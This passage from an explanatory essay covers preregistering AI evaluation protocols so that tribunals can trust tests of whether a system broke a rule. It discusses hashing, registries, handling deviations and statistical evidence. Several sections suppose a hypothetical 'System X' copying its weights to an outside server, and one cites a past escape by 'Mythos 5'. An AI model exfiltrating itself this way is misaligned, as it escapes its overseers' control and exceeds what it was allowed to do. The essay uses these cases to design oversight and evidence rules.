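If the two hashes match, the text existed by that date. This assumes that the authority is honest and that nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A tester can rely less on any one authority by using several in different countries.

The timestamp doesn't show that the tester registered the protocol before running the test, or followed it afterward. It also doesn't show whether the tester sealed other protocols. Hashing makes it easier to register many, because each one looks like a meaningless string until the tester reveals the text. So the registrar still has to read the full text before testing begins.

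PRML is a small open-source tool that automates most of these steps for AI tests. The main account of it is its developer's funding appeal on Manifund. The tool records nine fields in a file, hashes the file and obtains a timestamp. Afterwards, a checking program reports that the result passed, that it failed, or that someone tampered with the record.

The developer says PRML proves only that the tester set the pass mark before the run, not that the result is correct. It also lacks a standard way to connect a registered file with evidence from the run that followed, which a breach tester would need most. The developer is seeking $13,000 to build one. Hardly anyone uses the tool yet, and the developer plans to stop expanding it if no organisation requires it, integrates it or pays for it by February 1, 2027.

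One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. This is a good objection when both sides trust the firm that keeps the plan, because a dated copy in its files would be enough. A hash is more useful between rivals who have no firm they both trust.

### Closing the gaps that a timestamp leaves

A tester could register 100 protocols and reveal only one. To prevent this, the registrar gives each sealed protocol a consecutive number and publishes that number with the names of the tester and the system, so anyone can count the registrations. The tester must eventually open every protocol or explain why it is missing. Readers who know there were 100 tests can correct for them by requiring an error rate of 0.01% from each test instead of 1%.

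According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted blocks submissions that nearly duplicate earlier ones, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. A tester could still get around these safeguards by spreading protocols over several registries or filing them under other people's names. An agreement should name a single registry and ignore results from protocols registered anywhere else.

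The count can't reveal rehearsals that nobody registered, but the developer's logs may. If they show 2,000 suspiciously similar requests from the tester's account a week before registration, the tester would need to explain them. But a tester can rehearse from an account under another name, or on a private copy if anyone can download the model. The developer, as the accused, also has a reason to invent or delete entries. To address this, the developer can deposit a timestamped hash of each day's log, which would expose any later edit. It would then have to forge entries on the day itself to fake a rehearsal, probably before it knew about the accusation.

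Escrow means giving the sealed protocol to a third party that both sides trust. The third party can confirm when it received the text and compare it with what the tester did. It could also hold a frozen copy of the model, so that the developer can't replace it, and run the test itself. This gives the strongest protection against a tester who ignores the protocol, but it depends on the third party's honesty and competence. A secure enclave could reduce the reliance on honesty, because its signed hash identifies the software that ran. If the protocol includes the hash of the testing software, the two should match.

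### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes another way to prevent secret rehearsals. The tester registers the protocol, then runs it on the next suitable model to be released. Nobody outside the company building that model can have rehearsed on it.

The researchers tried this on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers presumed people wrote them all, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, a model judged which day was lower in calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The later day was lower about half the time.

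The researchers used 11 configurations, which varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. If a configuration produced a false effect, they called it a hack and checked whether it also worked on the next model. They tested 14 models from before the registration and six from after it.

| Task | True answer | Counts as a hack | Hacks that could be checked on a later model | Failed on the next model |
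|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Later day lower in calories | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The registered part of the study was much smaller. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the last model tested before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify after registration. With only seven cases, the true share of configurations that fail could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

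The food diary result is weaker evidence about tuned prompts than it seems. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so even if the models had been guessing, about 69% of the "hacks" would have disappeared on the next model. Only two results on that task reached 59%, the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. They deliberately used a lower bar of 53% to pick up small shifts. The design is still useful, because false effects should be screened out whether they come from luck or tuning.

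Committing in advance matters more than using a new model. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, so a researcher who waited and then searched could have found one. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a suitable model. In a simulation with real effects added to the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement of the same model did.

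Waiting doesn't help when the accusation concerns a system that already exists. If the tester suspects System X, version 4.2, a test of version 4.3 can't show whether the suspicion is correct, because the developer may have fixed or introduced the fault between versions. There is also no reason to wait under the absolute rule if experts have already confirmed a copy on an outside server.

The design would suit routine inspections. The parties could register a sealed protocol today and apply it to qualifying models that member companies release later. The tester must not have had early access to those models, which government institutes sometimes get. The protocol also has to define a qualifying model precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition. It should cover every qualifying release, because if it covered only the next one, a developer could use up the test by releasing a small,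 harmless model first.

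## Who asks for preregistered AI tests today, and who runs them?

Several groups of AI researchers recommend preregistration, and an international network of government institutes calls it best practice. The advice is voluntary, and few testers seem to follow it in a way that outsiders can check. The UK's AI Security Institute says it preregisters its tests, but its version of preregistration leaves out the final prompts and settings.

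### Advice from researchers

A 2025 checklist by Patricia Paskov and colleagues instructs testers to preregister their analysis, according to a review of earlier proposals in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). STREAM, a standard for how companies report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, asks for less. Its creators consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

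STREAM includes an item that asks a company to state what would prove its conclusions wrong and whether it preregistered those conditions. A company that didn't preregister them could apparently still satisfy the item by saying so, because STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test. Readers would still learn from the admission that the company may have chosen the conditions after seeing the scores.

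Preregistration should be easiest to introduce for randomised trials, which closely resemble trials in medicine because they compare people who use an AI system with people who don't. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats mandatory preregistration as a step institutions might take once the field matures. Its model is the TOP Guidelines, a set of transparency rules for scientific journals that a committee proposed in 2015. Thousands of journals adopted them, and a substantially revised version appeared in 2025. A similar ten-year schedule would be slow for AI, where developers release new models every few months.

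Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to make their procedures transparent and reproducible where they can. A registered protocol would be one way to do that.

The recommendations to preregister are less independent than they look, because Paskov led the checklist and also co-wrote the *PREP-Eval v1.0* template. The advice may well be right, but it comes from a small group of specialists and isn't evidence that testers in general agree.

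### Advice from governments

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark tests that software runs and usually grades. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary. NIST invited comments until March 31 and apparently hasn't issued a final version.

According to Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives, document their settings, track their results and qualify their claims. It lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. Readers can learn from good documentation which method an evaluator used, but not whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.

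The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its counterparts abroad belong to a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members had agreed on by February 2026, including that evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start and explain their methods when they report. The list doesn't include fixing the method in advance.

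The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide, *Best Practice*, on July 24, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). In the guide's glossary, the network's members describe preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but they don't include it in the step-by-step instructions.

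The glossary defines preregistration as approving the planned experiments and a draft report before setting up the model for testing. That wording is almost identical to the AI Security Institute's description of its own procedure from before February 2025. The UK is coordinating the network this year, so the endorsement may reflect one member's practice more than the separate experience of ten members. The definition also doesn't require a verifiable date or require the testing team to share the plan with anyone else.

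Some of the instructions come closer to a confirmatory test than the glossary does. The network advises evaluators to divide their questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out
- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final result, which evaluators shouldn't look at while tuning

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. An evaluator who did all this and sent the tuned prompts to a registrar before opening the third set would meet most of the requirements of a preregistered test.

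These proportions would suit a breach test badly. Suppose a rule permits violations in 1% of requests, and a tester has 1,000 requests and keeps 300 for the final result. To keep the risk of falsely accusing a system exactly at the limit below 1%, the tester would have to require at least nine violations before declaring a breach. The tester would then catch a system with double the permitted violation rate only about 15% of the time. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a breach tester would do better to reverse them and keep 700 requests for the final result.

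The guide's scope is a more serious limitation. The members left out tests of safeguards, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. They also left out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of AI agents, although they say many of the practices apply to agents too. The rate rule concerns refusals and propensity, and a test of the absolute rule would need an agent that can act on a computer. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, so it does not help decide how many violations amount to a breach. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next pay particular attention to agents.

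### A fixed limit isn't a fixed test

The strictest rule the network cites comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result comes from the thing under test, not a flaw in the method), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it).

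None of these creates a duty to register a protocol. A developer could run ten versions of a test, choose the most flattering one, and publish its code and settings in full, so that anyone could reproduce the result. To object, a regulator would have to argue that picking one version out of ten undermines internal validity, which would be a reasonable argument for preregistration.

Many AI companies have also adopted safety frameworks, which commit them to test for dangerous abilities and to act if a model has them. These commitments can fall short of preregistration by leaving details of the test open. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that gives novices "substantial help" in making a pathogen. That sets a limit in advance, but staff can still choose the questions, the number of attempts and the meaning of "substantial" after they see the first scores.

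A numerical limit is better, though it still leaves much of the test open. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it made the questions open-ended so the test would be harder and more realistic, which probably improved it. But if a company had set its limit at, say, 60% on the original questions, nobody could tell what score on the new ones would cross it. The company would have to specify the format, prompts, tools and grader when it set the limit.

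Proposals for binding standards remain at an early stage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, concerns outside bodies that would check AI companies. It recommends that a standards body define minimum requirements for their evaluations, including approved methods, report templates and acceptable ways of handling uncertainty. A registered protocol would fit on that list. The paper also warns that a lucrative evaluation industry could reduce its work to streamlined checklists. Preregistration is open to the same abuse, as shown by the psychology studies that earned a badge for preregistering and then departed from their plans.

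Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A body with that power could refuse to recognise a test if it hadn't received the protocol before the test began, much as medical journals threatened to refuse unregistered trials.

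### What the AI Security Institute means by preregistration

The AI Security Institute adopted its version of preregistration largely because testers were short of time. Staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. This gives research directors and external advisers time to find mistakes, and leaves testers with fewer decisions to make once testing starts.

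The table compares the institute's description with the protocol for System X.

| Item | AI Security Institute | System X |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | Included | Included |
| Plan for analysing the results | Included | Included |
| Elicitation | General guidelines | Exact limits on effort |
| Final prompts and settings | Left out | Included, or drawn by a fixed rule |
| Conclusions | Expected claims and headline statements | Exact sentences, with blanks for the counts |
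| Who holds the plan | The institute, with outside advisers giving feedback | An independent registrar |

Drafting the report first is a good practice that many academic preregistrations lack. It forces the team to think about which claims the data could support. But a team that has already written its headline may grade borderline answers to fit it.

Leaving out the final prompts makes sense when the institute is measuring how capable a model is, as it usually is, because it can't find the best prompts for a model it hasn't received. It also tunes its prompts on different tasks from the ones it scores, which removes much of the risk. The omission would matter more in a breach test, because the accused could ask how many sets of prompts the testers tried, and a plan that contains only guidelines wouldn't show this. The testers could fix this by registering a second time, after tuning and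 before the scored run.

The institute doesn't say how many tests it has prepared this way, and its description doesn't mention a registry or an outside time stamp. Research papers provide better examples of plans that outsiders can compare with the results, such as the physics study, which locked its judging scripts, and the study that registered a protocol for the next model to be released. Neither study was designed to prove that a system had broken a rule.

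### An empty field in a survey

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of how testers report their work, gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its record for each benchmark has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. That figure may not settle how many testers preregister.

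That figure probably doesn't measure adoption. Software compiled most of the records from existing catalogues, leaderboards and test logs, which may have had no field for a preregistration link. Reuel and colleagues also report 0.0% for the field that shows whether a benchmark is still maintained. The software never fills in that field, because developers have to volunteer the information, and the preregistration field may have stayed empty for the same reason. They also say that commitments made before a test belong in separate systems, such as preregistration registries. A benchmark's record is the wrong place to look for them anyway, because a tester would register a particular test of a particular model, and one benchmark can be used in hundreds of tests.

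In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, the records for 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. The survey also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. In those cases, the outside evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

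The software that collected the scores may have left out some of those settings even though the original papers reported them. Even so, testers seldom report the temperature with their results, so few of them probably register it beforehand.

Independent checks were rare too. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of those differences must come from different settings, since the survey didn't require matching set-ups, and it made no allowance for chance. But a regulator who found two such scores on either side of a legal limit would want to know which tester had settled on its method before running the test.

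Preregistration isn't unknown among these researchers. Reuel and colleagues preregistered the literature review behind their own survey.

### Why testers seldom register

Most AI tests aren't meant to decide whether a system broke a rule, and the network encourages evaluators to refine prompts and grading rubrics as they learn. For these tests, a record of the changes is often enough.

Lack of time is another reason, though it is weaker than it sounds. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies producing their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams testing under intense pressure. The AI Security Institute faces the same pressure and responds by planning earlier, but it can't tune its prompts earlier. To get around this, it has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the model the company will release. A breach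 tester could tune prompts on the proxy, register the final versions, and run them once on the real model. The result would depend on how similar the two models were, and the institute says nobody has worked out how to define that similarity precisely.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. The institute gives each major company and each pre-release test a code name, and only people on a named list see the details. A public registry entry with the system's name and the date would reveal a product the company hadn't launched. The registrar could publish a number and a code name at first, so that outsiders could still count the tests, and add the real name after the release.

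The prompts need protection for longer, because some would help criminals and all of them lose value once developers can train on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. One of those trusted bodies could hold a sealed protocol. The post covers only what evaluators should disclose, so they could follow all of its advice even if they settled on their method only after testing.

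Registration implies a promise that every registered test will end in a public result, but even a willing tester can't guarantee that if they need the developer's permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outsiders access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms are seldom public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and whether the results appear. Developers also gain little from a public list of tests, which would show which results they had kept quiet. Medical journals could overcome similar reluctance because researchers needed to publish. No one has comparable power over AI testers, and there is apparently no established registry designed for their work. The small PRML tool can date a protocol, but hardly anyone uses it.

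Some testers may already fix their methods privately. One assurance firm told PRML's developer that its assessment plans set the criteria before testing, and the AI Security Institute is arguably another example. A survey of published results would miss both, so it would probably underestimate adoption.

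## What should follow when a protocol was broken, or never existed?

Few testers register their methods, so the first serious accusation of a breach will probably rest on an unregistered test, or on one whose tester departed from the plan. A tribunal, meaning here a court, a regulator or a panel of arbitrators, will have to decide how much that matters. Throwing out every irregular test would be simple, but it would discard some good evidence, because following a protocol to the letter sometimes gives the wrong answer.

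### When the registered method is wrong

Gringras registered 500 questions to measure sycophancy, but realised after some data had come in that they were factual questions about AI, such as whether a model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras then registered an addendum with questions that did test sycophancy and kept the originals as a control. Keeping strictly to the first plan would have produced a precise measurement of something other than sycophancy.

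A bug in a grading program can do as much damage. In an exploratory side test of three software packages that companies use to build AI agents, a faulty search pattern created a false gap of 48 percentage points in scores on the factual questions. A missing formatting step also made it look as if a model never admitted uncertainty. Gringras found both mistakes by reading the raw replies alongside their scores. Neither mistake was in the preregistered main study, but a frozen grading script can easily contain similar mistakes, and a tester who refused to change the script would report an effect that didn't exist.

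System X's protocol allows changes that the tester explains before seeing the results they affect. But people usually discover bugs afterwards, often because a result looks odd. Suppose that, in a simpler version of the protocol, a script alone counts the violations. It finds 41 in 2,000 replies, well above the threshold of 32. The developer then shows that the script wrongly counted refusals that quote the request, which make up 17 of the 41. A tribunal would be foolish to insist on 41 when the true number is nearer 24.

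Accepting 24 straight away would also be rash, because the developer looked for mistakes that hurt it and had no reason to look for others. Someone who doesn't know the tally should regrade all 2,000 replies, including the ones the script cleared. If that turns up another 10 violations, the count is 34 and the breach stands.

### A missing fingerprint

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, treated their own deviation much more harshly. They ran four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning everything around a fixed model that affects its score, from the prompts to the program that reads its answers. In the fourth study, they were supposed to deposit "render hashes" (apparently fingerprints of the exact prompts the model would receive) before the first run of the replication stage. They missed that deadline and recorded the deviation only after they knew the results, so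 they labelled every result of the fourth study as descriptive, while the other three studies kept their status.

The downgrade mattered little, because the data wouldn't have supported a strong claim about differences between the study's ways of searching for a good harness anyway. All eight intervals for differences in balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, included zero.

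Such a rule would be too strict in a breach case. A missing hash removes one proof that the tester sent the registered prompts, but it doesn't change the replies. The developer's logs may provide another proof, since they show what arrived at its servers. If the logs match the registered text, the missing hash doesn't weaken the evidence.

An automatic downgrade would also be easy to exploit. A tester who dislikes the tally could point to a missing file, void the test and start again. An agreement should bar a party from benefiting from its own deviation.

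### Grading deviations

Some deviations are trivial and others seriously weaken a test, as Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) note in *RegCheck*. A tribunal could sort most of them by asking whether the tester had already seen results that the change might affect, and whether the change could alter the verdict.

| | Could not alter the verdict | Could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the tester saw results | Record it. | Treat it as an amendment if the registrar received it in time. |
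| Made after the tester saw results | Report the result both ways. The finding stands. | Keep the original verdict unless an independent party confirms a mistake. If the dispute remains, test again on fresh requests. |

Gringras's change log is a good test of this scheme. Four of its nine entries are marked as resolved because the final study did what the plan required. One of the other five is an ordinary amendment, in which Gringras added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, before unblinding the results.

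The scheme works less well for accidental changes. The plan allowed scaffolded runs 2,048 tokens of output, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. Because the change was unintentional, nobody could have reported it to a registrar. It could have affected the results, since 519 of the 625 empty replies that Gringras excluded from the study had hit the output limit.

For a deviation like this, the tribunal also needs to ask which side it favoured. Halving a system's output makes it harder to catch the system copying itself to an outside server. If the test found nothing, the error is a good reason to distrust the result. If the system copied itself anyway, the developer has little basis for objecting that the tester allowed it too little output.

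Another entry shows that the same deviation can be harmless to one claim and serious for another. Gringras replaced the registered statistical model with a different one. The drop in measured safety under the question-splitting scaffold was so far beyond chance that no reasonable change of model would erase it. ReAct, a scaffold that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered measured safety by only 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant in the full data but not when Gringras left out either Gemini or Claude Opus, so changing the statistical model might also have changed whether it was significant. The tribunal should therefore grade each deviation for each claim that depends on it.

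Gringras's table lists each registered item beside what the study did, but it gives no dates, so for most of the changes a reader can't tell whether they came before or after the results. A log of deviations in a breach test would need a date for every entry, preferably supplied by the registrar.

Many plans are too vague to break. Cummins and colleagues cite several studies that found registrations with too little detail to deviate from. If a tribunal punishes deviations but overlooks vagueness, testers will learn to write vague plans. The tribunal should treat any choice the protocol left open as one the tester made after seeing the results, unless the tester can prove otherwise.

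Someone also has to find the deviations, since researchers often don't disclose them, as the psychology badge studies showed. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Their free tool, RegCheck, is meant to speed up the comparison. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size. The program finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, and a language model judges whether they match. The user sees the original wording of both passages and can overrule the model. Clemens and Mahajan (2026) examine the same use of AI in economics in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*.

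AI has become much better at a related task, finding errors in policy research. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models caught about 30% of errors eighteen months earlier, and that one model caught 99% in July 2026 when each paper contained a single error. These figures cover errors in general rather than departures from a plan. They also leave out false alarms, which matter in a breach case because the accused would submit all of them. A program could list suspected deviations, but a person should confirm each one before the tribunal relies on it.

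### Do the same data count for less?

These questions reflect an old dispute in statistics over whether a result should count for less if the tester was prepared to stop early. Suppose two testers each send System X 1,000 requests and get identical results, with 16 violations at the same points in the sequence. The first tester always planned to send 1,000. The second checked the tally after every 200 and would have declared a breach as soon as the count looked significant at the 5% level, which happened only at the last check.

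Under the likelihood principle, a tester's plan for when to stop shouldn't affect how the results are interpreted. All the information in the data about an unknown rate is in the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible rate. For both testers, that probability is p¹⁶(1 − p)⁹⁸⁴, where p is the true violation rate. The data are about three times as probable if p is 2% as they are if p is 1%, and the testers' plans don't enter the calculation. In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that the stopping rule is therefore irrelevant to what the data mean. System X gave the same replies whatever the tester intended to do next, so it seems odd for those intentions to change the evidence.

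Deborah Mayo is the best-known critic of this view, and Lakens used her idea of severe testing to defend preregistration. For Mayo and other error statisticians, the strength of a result depends on how often the method behind it would mislead. When a system's true rate is exactly 1%, the patient method wrongly accuses it in 4.8% of tests and the impatient method in 8.3%. The impatient tester was more likely to accuse System X even if it complied, so error statisticians would treat that accusation as weaker evidence.

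The ratio of three is also the number of dollars the bettor in the e-value example would hold after these 1,000 requests, because that bet compares 2% with 1%. A breach test can mostly avoid choosing between the likelihood principle and error statistics. If the tester fixed the 2% in advance and the tribunal requires the ratio to reach 100, someone who accepts the likelihood principle can read a result that meets this threshold as strong evidence, and an error statistician can rely on the 1% limit on false accusations.

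The likelihood principle makes the stopping rule irrelevant when the tribunal has all the data, but it doesn't excuse a tester who hides some of them. Suppose a tester ran twenty batches of 1,000 requests on a system that breaks the rule on exactly 1% of requests, and showed the tribunal only the worst batch. The chance that this batch would contain at least 19 violations is about 13%, compared with 0.7% for a single batch. A follower of the likelihood principle would object as strongly as Mayo, because the calculation has to account for how the tester picked the batch.

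So a tribunal must judge both what it was shown and what it was not, and no formula can do that from the report alone. A registry lists what to ask for, though it doesn't guarantee an answer. *Research-grade AI*, from BITSS, a group that promotes openness in social science, reports on more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had preregistered. After eight or nine years, its team could trace only 42% to publicly available results. In a breach case, a tribunal could at least demand the missing 58%, whereas without registration it wouldn't know that any results were missing.

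### What American judges ask of an expert

American courts have faced a similar problem. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The published studies of patients had found no such link. The families' experts relied partly on reanalysing those studies, so they chose their methods after the data were known.

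In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested five factors to consider, none of them decisive on its own: whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique produces errors, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

An unregistered breach test does poorly on the court's error-rate requirement because outsiders can't tell how many batches the tester ran. A registered protocol would help the test meet both that requirement and the one on controlling standards, if the tester followed it. The court didn't mention preregistration, and an expert can meet its requirements in other ways.

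The case then went back to a federal appeals court, which ruled against the families in 1995. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that it matters a great deal whether experts are describing research they did independently of the lawsuit or opinions they developed in order to testify. Research done beforehand is less likely to favor the side that is paying. Experts who did the work for the case need some other objective sign that it is sound, such as peer review or a precise account of their method supported by an outside source.

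Almost every breach test would fall into the category Kozinski distrusted, because testers run them to support or answer an accusation. But the ruling exempts fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, whose main use is in court, and breach testing resembles those fields more than it resembles drug research. A laboratory can't show that it matched a fingerprint for a purpose unrelated to crime, so its credibility has to come from fixed procedures and checks. A dated protocol could give a breach tester credibility in the same way.

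The comparison has limits because the *Daubert* rules are mostly meant to keep weak science away from juries. Disputes between countries usually go to judges or arbitrators, who tend to admit nearly all evidence and then decide how much weight to give it.

### Three ways to treat an unregistered test

If no protocol was registered, a tribunal could refuse to find a breach, count the lack of a protocol as one weakness among others, or set the old test aside and have someone independent repeat it on fresh runs. The table applies each policy to unregistered tests.

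| Case | No protocol, no finding | Weigh the evidence | Repeat on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rule, System X 4.2 still available | No breach until someone runs a registered test | A breach if the excess is large and the records are good | The new test decides |
| Rate rule, version 4.2 withdrawn | No breach, permanently | A breach if the excess is large and the records are good | Impossible |
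| Absolute rule, well-documented escape | No breach | Breach | A clean repeat would settle nothing |
| Absolute rule, same escape, version withdrawn | No breach | Breach | Impossible |

Refusing to find a breach works well in the first case. A new test of 2,000 requests might cost $20 for the model's replies, plus the experts' time, so an honest accuser loses little by registering a protocol and starting again. The policy also gives testers a strong reason to register. It rightly applies equally to a developer that offers an unregistered clean result in its defence.

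The same policy is indefensible in the third case. If System X copied itself to a rented server during an ordinary customer's task, there would be no protocol because nobody was running a test. The records and the copy itself would prove that it happened, and reruns would add nothing, as with Mythos 5's attack.

Even under the absolute rule, hindsight can bias a decision if a definition is ambiguous. Suppose System X transferred its weights to the server but never started the copy, and the agreement doesn't specify whether that counts as a violation. Anyone who decides now will know which interpretation would put System X in breach. Courts in many countries interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A tribunal could do the same here, then have the parties clarify the definition for future cases.

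For the rate rule, repeating the test is the best policy while the model is available, but only if the second tester works independently and registers a protocol, because otherwise the new test is as suspect as the first.

Reusing the first tester's software is also risky. Xu and Chen's project began with an apparent improvement that held up on a second set of questions. Later audits traced it to replies that the original set-up had failed to read. The audits also found that the software had sent the model the reference answer along with each question, including in every repeat. When Xu and Chen planted faults in a testing pipeline, one at a time, repeating the test through that pipeline reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. Fresh requests protect against a lucky sample but not against a fault that affects every run, so the second tester needs separate software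 and separate graders, and should read some of the raw replies.

### When the model is gone

The hardest case is when nobody registered the test of a rate rule and the developer has since withdrawn the version tested. A tribunal that always demands a protocol or a repeat test would give developers an easy defence, because they could withdraw a model as soon as they heard of a damaging result.

Whether a system broke a rule still matters after the system has been withdrawn. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. That makes sense for a finding that a system is safe, which is no use once the system has changed. But a finding of breach describes what version 4.2 did while the public was using it, and a fine or a duty to compensate victims can still depend on that finding.

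A large enough excess of violations can rule out luck. Suppose a test found 32 violations in 2,000 requests, just enough for a breach under System X's protocol. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a tester would need to run about 90 such tests in secret to have an even chance of getting one result that bad. That would cost around $1,800, which a government could easily afford. To have the same chance of getting 45 violations, the tester would need more than 750,000 secret tests, at a cost of about $15 million, which is implausible.

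Even with 45 violations, the tester may have tried several wordings or sets of grading instructions and kept the harshest, so the tribunal has to go back to the records. New graders can regrade the stored replies without knowing the original verdicts, using instructions that the parties register first. This removes the tester's choice of grader. If the developer's logs contain real conversations with version 4.2, a registered sample of them could also replace the prompts the tester chose.

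A tester can prepare for this by keeping some replies ungraded. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a similar safeguard for AI agents that search for better forecasting methods. Software logs the whole search, and the researchers then evaluate the resulting methods on data held back until the end. A breach tester could collect 4,000 replies, develop the grading rules on half and leave the other half unopened. If the developer withdrew the model the next day, the parties could still register the grading rules and run a nearly confirmatory test on the unopened half. Critics could still challenge the choice of requests, but the tester couldn't have fitted the grading to those 2,000 replies.

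If the developer deleted the model and its logs, the tribunal has to decide whether to hold that against the developer. In American federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. Proving intent would be hard when companies retire models every few months for ordinary reasons. An agreement could avoid disputes over intent by requiring developers to keep a sealed copy of every released version for, say, two years. Someone could then still run a registered test after the public version had gone.
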